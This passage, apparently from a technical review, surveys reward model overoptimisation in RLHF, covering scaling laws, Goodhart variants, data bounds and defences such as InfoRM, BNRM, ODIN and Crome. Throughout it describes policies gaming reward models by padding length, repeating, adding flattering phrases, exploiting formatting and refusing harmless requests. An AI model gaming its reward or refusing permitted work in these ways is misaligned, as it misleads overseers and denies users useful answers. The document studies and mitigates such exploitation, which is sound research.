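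The same experiments show how much a policy can worsen when its training continues too long. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained on gold labels, the policy's Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses, here as decided by the gold model) rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With the same judge before its training on gold labels, the policy's rating at that step was 542. The judge trained on gold labels was therefore the better choice only if policy training stopped before the rating fell too far.

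One might expect a larger policy to exploit a reward model faster. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one started higher and gained less, but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold rewards was also almost the same. As Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, points out, this finding rests on just two sizes. Later evidence is also thin:

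- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger ones did better according to a panel of stronger judges, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate in all three.
- Canale cites a result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. The training methods there learned from preferences without a separate reward model.

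Larger policies gave better outputs, but in two of these three comparisons exploitation was about the same at every policy size. The third did not use a separate reward model.

Developers can also interrupt the process, collecting fresh labels on the policy's latest outputs and training a new reward model before they continue. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting a distance d into k rounds changes the reinforcement learning law to

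R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Four rounds would therefore add about 1.39βd to the final gold reward. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small language models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The reward models became more robust from round to round, so the coefficients probably do not stay the same. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. The results were better than those from the robot experiments, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and every variant still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

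### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction helps explain the two terms in the laws above.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Among outputs with a proxy reward of s, the average true reward is

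E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so half of any gain in the proxy is real. Outputs with a proxy reward of 4 have an average true reward of 2, and those with a proxy reward of 6 have an average of 3. If the error has nine times the variance of the true reward, only a tenth of the gain is real. The fraction is positive for any variances, so under these assumptions the average true reward never falls as the proxy rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Applying the discount corrects the developer's estimate of the true reward but doesn't change which output is the best choice.

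The assumption about normal distributions matters. If very large errors are much more common than very large true rewards, a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from an excellent output, and the average true reward falls back towards that of a random output. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful.

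Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. The reward model may have learned too simple a rule, or the relationship between the proxy and the true reward may change outside the familiar range. Suppose that adding L hundred words to an answer is really worth L − 0.1L², and that no answer in the training data adds more than 100 words. A reward model that values the addition at L is wrong by at most 0.1 on that data. As the policy adds more words, the proxy keeps rising, while the true reward peaks at 500 extra words and falls back to zero at 1,000. This has the same form as the best-of-n law, with L in place of d, α = 1 and β = 0.1. The robot arm that folded up and spun is an example from an experiment.

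Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal, as when a policy adds words without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires an intervention, such as changing how the policy writes. Best-of-n only selects among answers the policy would have written anyway, so the long answers it picks may still be the informative ones. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely and expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data.

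In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals deliberately manipulates the measure. In the traditional story, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate the measure this way, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for policies that could.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in α mainly to regressional effects and the β term mostly to extremal ones. This is an interpretation, as the experiments did not separate the two, but it fits the finding that larger reward models have a lower β. It also suggests that features that keep tracking the task on unfamiliar outputs should lower β and so postpone the fall in true reward, even if noise still makes the proxy overestimate that reward.

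### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a deliberately simple model. There is a fixed pool of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The policy then picks a relevant response, but its average KL divergence from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards can be at most K. However cleverly it uses the comparisons, its average gain over μ satisfies

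gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, because the policy needs both data to guide it and a KL budget large enough to let it move.

The proof has two halves. The first concerns the budget K. Under the base policy, the reward of the chosen response has the plain normal distribution, which means that the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. A standard inequality limits how much an average can rise when a distribution moves by a KL divergence of K, and here it gives

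gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Mroueh had already proved a √KL ceiling of this kind for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. This ceiling depends on those tails and is the same for every training algorithm.

The second half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward remains μ. The policy can therefore do no better than the best relevant response among those compared, or μ if none is better. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant. Let Z be the amount by which the best of these exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Replacing the maximum by a sum shows that the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).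 Taking logarithms gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t completes the proof.

The bound is also close to the best possible. If the developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, the labels determine their complete ranking, and a policy can pick the top-ranked response from a random subset whose size depends on K. When K and p√M are both large, this policy gains at least about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√M)}). The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. The same holds when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model.

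Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, adding data raises it slowly. With p = 1 and a large enough K, 600 comparisons give a bound of σ√(2 log 1,201), or about 3.8σ. With 300,000 comparisons it is about 5.2σ, so 500 times the data raises the bound by little more than a third. The policy also needs a larger KL budget to use the extra data, about 13.3 nats instead of 7.1. For best-of-n, this requires roughly 1.6 million samples instead of 3,300.

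To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons by increasing the number of prompts included. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each amount of data.

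For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and one based on log M explained 99.0%. These two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. Curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fit better than log M for the two larger proxies, but the two were indistinguishable in the test for the smallest. The fits were a little looser when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. Since a and b were free in every fit, the results support slow, logarithmic growth much more strongly than the exact formula or its constants.

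### What the theory leaves out

The theory can explain why true reward stops rising as the policy is optimised harder, but not why it falls. Its ideal proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the labels, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, and optimising the proxy harder cannot lower the average true reward. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, most of all on unfamiliar outputs, in ways the theory does not describe. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, but Aouad and colleagues found that the gold rewards for four prompts were not normal and had longer tails towards low rewards.

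The theory's larger omission is the representation. It assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so a label on one response carries no information about any response outside the comparisons. In the experiment, however, all 128 test prompts were new, and best-of-n chose among responses that no comparison had included. Taken literally, the theory allows no gain there. The proxies did achieve gains, so their features carried information from labelled responses to unlabelled ones.

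Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well the data generalises across prompts. Only the product pM enters the bound, so raising p from 0.01 to 1 has the same effect as collecting 100 times the data. With 600 comparisons, this increase in p raises the bound from about 2.3σ to 3.8σ. But p can't exceed 1, and even at p = 1 the theory covers only responses that someone has compared.

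A good representation could do much more than this. Suppose the true reward depended only on how technical an answer was, and the reward model already had a feature that measured this exactly, but the developer didn't know whether judges wanted more of it or less. One noiseless comparison between answers that differed in this feature would show which they wanted, and that would be enough to rank every possible answer. Only the KL budget would then limit the gain, and a budget of 8 nats would allow 4σ, compared with the maximum of 1.5σ that a single comparison can support when rewards are independent.

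## Does compressing the reward model's representation remove what policies exploit?

The pairwise loss does little to keep incidental features out of a reward model's representation. One proposed defence limits how much information the representation can carry. If it can hold only information that helps predict preferences, it should lose incidental features, leaving the policy less to exploit. But features such as length often help predict preferences, so a compressed representation can still keep them.

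### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(S; Y) = Σ p(s, y) log [p(s, y) / (p(s) p(y))]

The mutual information between S and Y is zero when they are independent. A preference label with two equally likely values has an uncertainty of log 2, or 0.69 nats, so a feature that always matches the label carries 0.69 nats of information about it. A feature that matches it 80% of the time carries 0.19 nats, and one that matches it half the time carries none.

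Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 2000 as a way to learn compact representations. The aim is a representation that keeps as much information as possible about some target and as little as possible about everything else in the input. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, applied this to reward models. In their notation, X is a prompt with its two outputs, Y is the preference label, and S is the compressed representation. Training should maximise

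I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

The first term is the information S carries about the label. The second is the additional information S carries about the outputs, such as the topic of the prompt. Here β sets the strength of compression and is unrelated to the KL penalty or the scaling laws.

### From the objective to a loss

InfoRM's encoder is a language model whose last layer produces two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, for each dimension of S. Miao and colleagues then add random noise:

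s = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution

A small network g turns s into the score. The noise limits the information, because g can't reliably tell two outputs apart if their means are close together compared with σ.

Computing either mutual information exactly would require the distribution over all possible texts, so the researchers maximise a lower bound on the objective. They first replace I(X; S | Y) with I(X; S), which is at least as large. They then replace I(X; S) with the average KL divergence between the encoder's output distribution and a standard normal distribution, which is again at least as large. Finally, they replace I(S; Y) with the average log-probability that the reward model gives to the correct label. Apart from a constant, this can't exceed I(S; Y), because no predictor can extract more information from S than S contains. The resulting loss for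 one pair is

loss = −log σ(g(s_w) − g(s_l)) + β [K(x_w) + K(x_l)]

where the first σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, x_w and x_l are the preferred and rejected outputs with their prompt, and K is the KL divergence for one output:

K = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), summed over the dimensions of S

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every output adds nothing to K, but it contains only noise. Suppose a dimension instead has μ = 1 for long outputs, μ = −1 for short ones, and σ = 0.5 for both. It adds 0.82 to K for each output, so with β = 0.1 it adds 0.16 to the loss for each pair of outputs. Keeping the dimension is worthwhile only if it lowers the pairwise loss by more than 0.16 on average. For comparison, guessing would give a pairwise loss of 0.69.

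Replacing I(X; S | Y) with I(X; S) changes the objective very little, even though the loss then also penalises information about the label. Because the encoder receives only the outputs, I(X; S) = I(S; Y) + I(X; S | Y), and substituting this into the new objective gives the old one with a slightly different β. Training with β = 0.1 corresponds to an original β of about 0.11.

### A test with a known true reward

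In their 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplying the labels. The proxy reward models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. In one version of the data, Miao and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

With the standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward fell late in training while the proxy reward kept rising, whereas both rose throughout with InfoRM. The flipped labels made the standard proxy much less stable but had little effect on InfoRM. InfoRM was also more robust when the policy trained on prompts from a different dataset.

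The researchers then added a KL penalty to the standard proxy and tested several strengths on the noisy data. Increasing the penalty up to 0.001 helped, but stronger penalties limited the policy's improvement, and InfoRM did better than every strength tested. This experiment is the cleanest evidence for InfoRM because it measures the gold reward directly, although the models were small and the policy was trained only for a fixed run.

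### Exploits as outliers

InfoRM's second idea is to look for exploitation in the compressed representation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared the outputs of four language models on 15 datasets before and after reinforcement learning. They asked GPT-4 to mark outputs that were highly repetitive, refused harmless requests or went off topic. One marked output answered a question about soil for cacti, then explained how to move a succulent outdoors. In InfoRM's compressed space, marked outputs consistently lay far from the reference policy's outputs, while ordinary outputs from the trained policy lay close to the reference policy's. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploits.

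The researchers measure how far away an output is by its Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √[(s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)]

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's outputs in the compressed space. The formula measures distance relative to how much those outputs normally vary in each direction. If the axes are uncorrelated and the outputs have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, moving 0.5 units along the first gives a distance of 0.5, while the same move along the second gives 5. Euclidean distance is 0.5 for both moves, and in the paper's comparison it failed to separate exploits from ordinary outputs.

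This distance has two uses. As a penalty during training, which the paper calls IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation), it changes the policy's objective to the average of

r(x, y) − γ · D(s)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. A KL penalty discourages any change in the probabilities of the policy's outputs. IBL leaves the policy free to change its wording as long as the compressed representation stays in familiar territory.

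The other use is to measure severity, with the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). If the reference representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each output can be given a p-value. MOP is the share of the policy's outputs with a p-value below 0.01. For example, with 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for reference outputs, and an output counts as an outlier if its D² exceeds about 168. The p-values are approximate because the researchers discard extreme reference outputs to make the rest look more normal. Under standard reward models, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In tests on Llama2-7B, stopping training at that point gave better policies than a KL penalty did.

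Miao and colleagues also connect IBL to pessimism, which means scoring an output lower where the reward model's estimate is less certain. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the features in s, and the training data determine the weights only to within some margin of error. The lowest score consistent with that margin is the estimated score minus a multiple of a Mahalanobis distance, so maximising this lowest score resembles training with IBL. The proof assumes a linear head and preference pairs that came from the reference policy. InfoRM's head is a small nonlinear network, and the pairs in the main experiments came from public Anthropic datasets, so the result is better read as a motivation for IBL than as a guarantee.

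IBL and MOP can detect only exploits that make the compressed representation unusual. If a confident falsehood has the same representation as a correct answer, it will have an ordinary distance and a high score. GPT-4's instructions covered repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, but not flattery or convincing errors, so the experiments don't show whether subtler exploits are also outliers. A low MOP is also weak evidence that IBL works, since IBL trains the policy to reduce the distance that MOP measures.

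### Results on larger models

The main experiments used four policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Miao and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then trained the policies on an equal mix of both kinds of prompt. There was no gold reward model, so GPT-4 was used to compare the final policies' outputs, with each pair presented in both orders. GPT-4's reliability as a judge is a separate question. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won, tied and lost against a standard reward model.

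| Policy | Helpful prompts, no KL penalty on opponent | Helpful prompts, KL penalty on opponent | Harmless prompts, KL penalty on opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5 / 27.6 / 13.9 | 64.4 / 25.7 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5 / 39.4 / 20.1 | 63.1 / 24.8 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 47.6 / 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5 / 15.9 / 8.6 | 70.5 / 20.4 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 29.5 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 / 15.5 / 13.4 | 62.1 / 23.2 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 32.5 / 37.8 |

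InfoRM won easily on helpful prompts. On harmless prompts, the standard reward model with a KL penalty did about as well, and beat InfoRM on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. InfoRM also lost narrowly with those two models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate set of safety prompts. So the paper's statement that InfoRM consistently outperforms existing reward models is too strong. The paper notes that InfoRM's performance on harmless prompts still declined late in training.

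IBL helped most where InfoRM was weakest. On Llama2-7B, InfoRM with IBL won 39.2% of comparisons against InfoRM alone on harmless prompts, tied 44.5% and lost 16.3%. On helpful prompts, it won 28.2%, tied 47.6% and lost 24.2%, a margin of 4 points. InfoRM with IBL also beat the standard reward model with a KL penalty on harmless prompts for all four policies, by 7 to 27 points.

The researchers also tried using twice as many helpful prompts as harmless ones, a mix they expected to reduce exploitation. InfoRM on its own then beat the standard model with a KL penalty by 44.4% to 11.4% on harmless prompts. The close results in the last column of the table may therefore depend on the equal mix of prompts.

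InfoRM also improved accuracy on preference pairs. It gained between 1.2 and 3.8 points on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, but only between 0.4 and 1.2 points on RM-Bench, where length and formatting can favour the wrong answer. If compression had removed most of the models' reliance on length and formatting, the gains should have been largest on RM-Bench.

### Why compression can keep the wrong feature

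InfoRM's objective rewards the encoder for keeping information that predicts the label, whether or not that information is about quality. The encoder should drop a feature unrelated to the labels, because keeping it increases K without improving prediction. But if judges usually prefer longer answers, dropping length would raise the pairwise loss.

In some cases, strong compression could even remove the causal feature and keep the spurious one. Suppose the longer output is preferred in 90% of training pairs, while the network's estimate of which output is more correct matches the label in only 80%, because judging correctness is hard. Suppose also that the two features' errors are independent, and that the representation stores each feature completely or not at all.

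| What the representation stores | Information about the label | Total information stored |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.37 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Estimated correctness | 0.19 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Both | 0.44 nats | 1.27 nats |

Once the representation includes length, adding correctness provides only 0.07 more nats of information about the label but requires 0.57 more nats of storage. Increasing β, which compresses the representation more, therefore removes correctness before length. I(S; Y) − βI(X; S) is highest with both features if β is below about 0.13, with length alone if β is between 0.13 and 0.53, and with neither if β is higher.

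Mild compression doesn't solve the problem either. If the reward model keeps both features and fits the labels perfectly, length adds log 9, or 2.2, to the score gap and correctness adds log 4, or 1.4. The model would still score a long answer it classifies as incorrect above a short one it classifies as correct.

These percentages are invented, and different ones would move the thresholds. The example also shows that compression doesn't automatically favour simple features. Recording which output is longer takes one bit, and so does recording which is correct. Length has the advantage here because a network can measure it exactly, while its estimate of correctness is unreliable. If that estimate were the better predictor, strong compression would keep it and drop length.

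InfoRM most likely helps by preventing overfitting. With limited data, some features match the labels by chance, and a standard reward model can learn them. Compression pushes the model to drop features that seem to help only slightly. This fits the simulation, in which flipped labels hurt the standard proxy much more than InfoRM. Miao and colleagues also cite a theorem in which less mutual information between input and representation gives a tighter bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss. However, that bound concerns new data from the training distribution, and a policy under optimisation produces outputs from a different distribution.

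The paper's ablations don't show whether InfoRM removes predictive spurious features. On Llama2-7B, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model, and IBL shortened them further. This is encouraging, but the answers could also be shorter because the policies stopped repeating themselves. A direct test would change an answer's length while holding its quality fixed and check whether the reward model's score changed.

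When the researchers also varied β, MOP rose late in training for values below 0.1 and stayed low for values of 0.1 or higher. The win rate was best at 0.1, and they attribute its decline at higher values to the loss of useful information. That is consistent with the example above, but they did not measure which features survived at each value, so it's unclear whether the encoder lost causal features before spurious ones. Compression alone does not separate causal from spurious predictive features, which methods such as CausalRM attempt to do.

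### Sparse, non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, restrict the representation in a different way. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) computes the score from up to 1,024 factors:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

θ_k measures how strongly factor k is present in this particular output, and Φ_k is the weight that the factor has for every output. Neither can be negative. If a length factor has a strength of 5 but a weight of 0.01, it adds just 0.05 to the score.

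BNRM treats both the strengths and the weights as uncertain. For each one, the network learns a Weibull distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, and draws samples from it during training. The loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l) + η (KL_θ + KL_Φ)

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs. The two KL terms measure how far the learned distributions are from priors whose density is highest at zero, so they discourage the model from using factors that it doesn't need. Duan and colleagues expect this sparsity to work in two stages. With few factors active in any one output, each factor should come to stand for something distinct, such as length or safety. Sparse weights should then switch off the factors that don't help across the whole dataset.

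The second stage faces the same objection as InfoRM. A length factor that predicts labels across the whole dataset is useful, so sparsity gives no reason to switch it off. It's also unclear how much the priors contribute. The researchers set η to 0.00001 in the main experiment, where accuracy on RewardBench was 72.5%. Making η ten times smaller gave 72.7%, although the average over four test sets was best at the original value. Much of the sparsity may instead come from an activation function that sets negative values to zero.

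BNRM still predicts preferences better than a standard reward model does. The paper also retrained InfoRM, which gives a useful check on that method by a different group. These are the accuracies for reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 40,000 training pairs:

| Test set | Standard | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (source of the training data) | 68.8% | 71.6% | 74.2% |
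| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.4% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Both methods improved on the standard model in every row. BNRM's advantage over InfoRM was less consistent. With a newer Gemma model and 400,000 pairs, InfoRM scored 80.7% on RewardBench and BNRM scored 79.5%. BNRM did particularly well with little data. When trained on 1,000 pairs, it matched the RewardBench score of a standard model trained on 20,000. Its advantage also remained large when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. As with InfoRM, these results suggest that much of the benefit comes from avoiding overfitting.

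On the hard part of RM-Bench, BNRM reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.488 to 0.123, but its accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, from 33.6% to 36.3%. A reward model that ignored length and formatting and could not detect correctness should score about 50%, so BNRM was still relying on something that favoured the wrong answers. Formatting is an obvious candidate. Accuracy rose more, by 6.5 points, on the easy part of the benchmark, where style favours the right answer.

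The factors support this reading. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret some of the 20 factors with the highest weights, based on the outputs in which each was strongest. One factor responded to numbered steps, bullet points and subheadings, and GPT-5 described it as capturing instructional style more than correctness. Another was strongest in an answer that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Judges had rejected that answer, but because no weight can be negative, the factor could only raise its score. Sparsity made these features easier to find, which may help a developer remove them by hand, but it didn't stop them from affecting the score.

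The researchers also tested whether BNRM resists optimisation, using best-of-n with up to 405 samples and scoring the selected outputs with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With the newer Gemma model, the standard proxy's selections had the highest proxy rewards but the lowest gold rewards, while BNRM's selections had the highest gold rewards. This is direct evidence of less exploitation, though 405 samples correspond to a KL divergence of only 5 nats, half of what Gao and colleagues reached.

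Reinforcement learning with BNRM gave mixed results on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, while a second policy's barely changed, from 62.1% to 62.3%. (These averages are calculated from the scores listed in the paper. The paper reports gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points, but its averages for the starting policies don't match those scores.) Most of the first policy's gain came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%. Training on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so the gain probably reflects a change in how it answered questions. Policies trained with InfoRM averaged 67.4% and 62.0%, almost the same as before training.

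Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training with BNRM. On average they preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original 31%, but one preferred the trained policy by 50% to 20% and the other by only 52% to 42%. Neither expert compared the BNRM policy with one trained on a standard reward model, so their judgements can't show how much of the improvement came from the sparse factors.

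## Can a reward model be taught to ignore features that do not cause quality?

InfoRM and BNRM can't remove a spurious feature that predicts the preference labels well. Removing it requires information from another source. A developer can name a feature, such as length, and train the reward model to ignore it. Alternatively, a language model can name the features that make an answer good and write examples in which those features change. A recent method, CausalRM, is designed to separate causal from spurious features without naming any.

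### Removing a feature by name

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put two heads on one representation. One head gives a quality score r_Q, the other gives a length score r_L, and the sum of the two has to predict the preference labels. A further term in the loss depends on how each score correlates with the number of tokens in the answer:

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term pushes the two heads to use unrelated directions in the representation. After training, the developer discards the length head and optimises the policy against r_Q alone.

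On a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut a rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 mostly rated the resulting policies higher than other policies whose answers were equally long, including some trained with a direct length penalty.

However, the quality head still favours longer answers, even though its scores have almost no correlation with length. It agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the quality head chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for a standard reward model. This is probably because the training term measures correlation across a batch of answers to many different prompts. A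 score can be uncorrelated with length across prompts and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, extend the idea to any attribute that a developer can measure. Ideally, changing the attribute and nothing else would leave the score the same, a property called counterfactual invariance. Training for it directly would require matched versions of each answer, and it's hard to turn a 100-word answer into a 50-word one without changing anything else. The researchers therefore aim for statistical independence between score and attribute. For length, they sort answers into bins from short to long and use the loss

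pairwise loss + λ · (sum of MMD over all pairs of bins)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they match. Penalizing it therefore pushes the reward model to give short and long answers the same distribution of scores. A "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

Wang and colleagues point out that independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose a reward model adds a point for length on factual questions and subtracts one for length on requests for poems. If the prompts are evenly mixed, the scores of long and short answers could have the same distribution overall. A policy would still learn to pad its factual answers.

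Independence can also be too strict a requirement. If long answers in the data are better on average, a score that measured quality perfectly would fail the test. Suppose long answers have an average quality of 1 and short ones an average of 0, with the same spread. To make the distributions match, the reward model could subtract 1 from the score of every long answer, so that a long answer of quality 1.5 would tie with a short one of quality 0.5. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that the part of an answer unaffected by the attribute is also independent of it. The conditional version should reduce the problem, because it compares long preferred answers only with short preferred ones.

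In their sycophancy test, the researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer 80% of the time and in front of the rejected answer otherwise. They then trained policies and drew 50 answers to each test prompt. With a standard reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and its conditional version reduced it to 19.8%. The effect is large, but the user in these prompts always suggests the correct answer, so the test measures reliance on a phrase rather than willingness to endorse a mistake.

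The penalty can reduce accuracy as well as bias. In a test on film reviews, the policy had to classify reviews as positive or negative, using training data in which words about music, acting or comedy were misleading clues. The conditional penalty cut the average size of the bias from 18.2 to 6.2 points, but accuracy on reviews containing those words fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy to 88.0% but left more of the bias, 11.7 points. On restaurant reviews, both versions reduced bias and improved accuracy, so the effect on accuracy depends on the data.

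Both methods protect only against features that someone has thought of and can measure. Length is easy to count, but few developers would have listed goblins as a feature to remove. Removing one feature can also increase reliance on another, as when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length and got more confident answers.

### Following one answer through Crome

It may be easier to list what makes an answer good than to list every feature that doesn't. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), a method developed at Google DeepMind. Crome leaves the reward model's structure unchanged and adds training pairs written by a language model, which in the paper is Gemini 2.0 Flash.

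It builds on an earlier method called RRM (robust reward model training, 2024), which also adds training pairs. RRM pairs a good answer to one question with an answer to a different question and labels the first as better. This teaches the reward model to prefer relevant answers, but does little to help it choose between two relevant ones.

The paper follows one example through Crome's pipeline. A user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer lists greenhouse gases and changes in land use, and explains that the gases trap heat. The rejected answer has a similar table without that explanation, and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

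1. **Naming the attributes.** Gemini lists five attributes that matter for this question and weights them: accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). It then lists what would raise or lower each one. For example, explaining how a gas causes warming raises accuracy.
2. **Making answers worse.** Gemini rewrites the preferred answer once per attribute, with instructions to damage that attribute and preserve the rest. In the version with lower accuracy, the gases "make the sky brighter". Crome labels the original as better than each damaged version.
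3. **Making answers better.** Gemini also improves the rejected answer, one attribute at a time. The version with higher accuracy explains that the gases trap heat. Crome labels each improved version as better than the original.
4. **Checking the edits.** Gemini checks whether each edit changed only its target. All five damaged versions passed, while the attempt to make the rejected answer more concise failed.
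5. **Adding ties.** Crome takes two of these answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, such as how to boil an egg. Neither answer is any use now, so Crome labels the pair as a tie, whatever the differences in length and style.
6. **Filtering.** A reward model trained on the original data predicts the label of every new pair. Crome keeps a pair only if the prediction is off by more than 0.2. It would discard a tie that this model put at 60–40, for example, and keep one that it put at 80–20.

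The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original one, which has roughly 60,000 pairs. Ordinary pairs use the usual pairwise loss. For a tie, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two scores

This is smallest, at 0.69, when Δ = 0. It rises to 0.81 when the scores differ by 1 and to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

### How much Crome improves the reward model

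Srivastava and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback. One gives each answer its own score, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The other reads both answers together and picks one. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model as the base, the paper reports gains over RRM on RewardBench of up to 5.4 points on average, 13.2 points in safety and 7.2 points in reasoning. The averages over three training runs are slightly smaller:

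| Reward model | Average | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, reads both answers | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM, reads both answers | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome, reads both answers | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Standard, scores each answer | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM, scores each answer | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome, scores each answer | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

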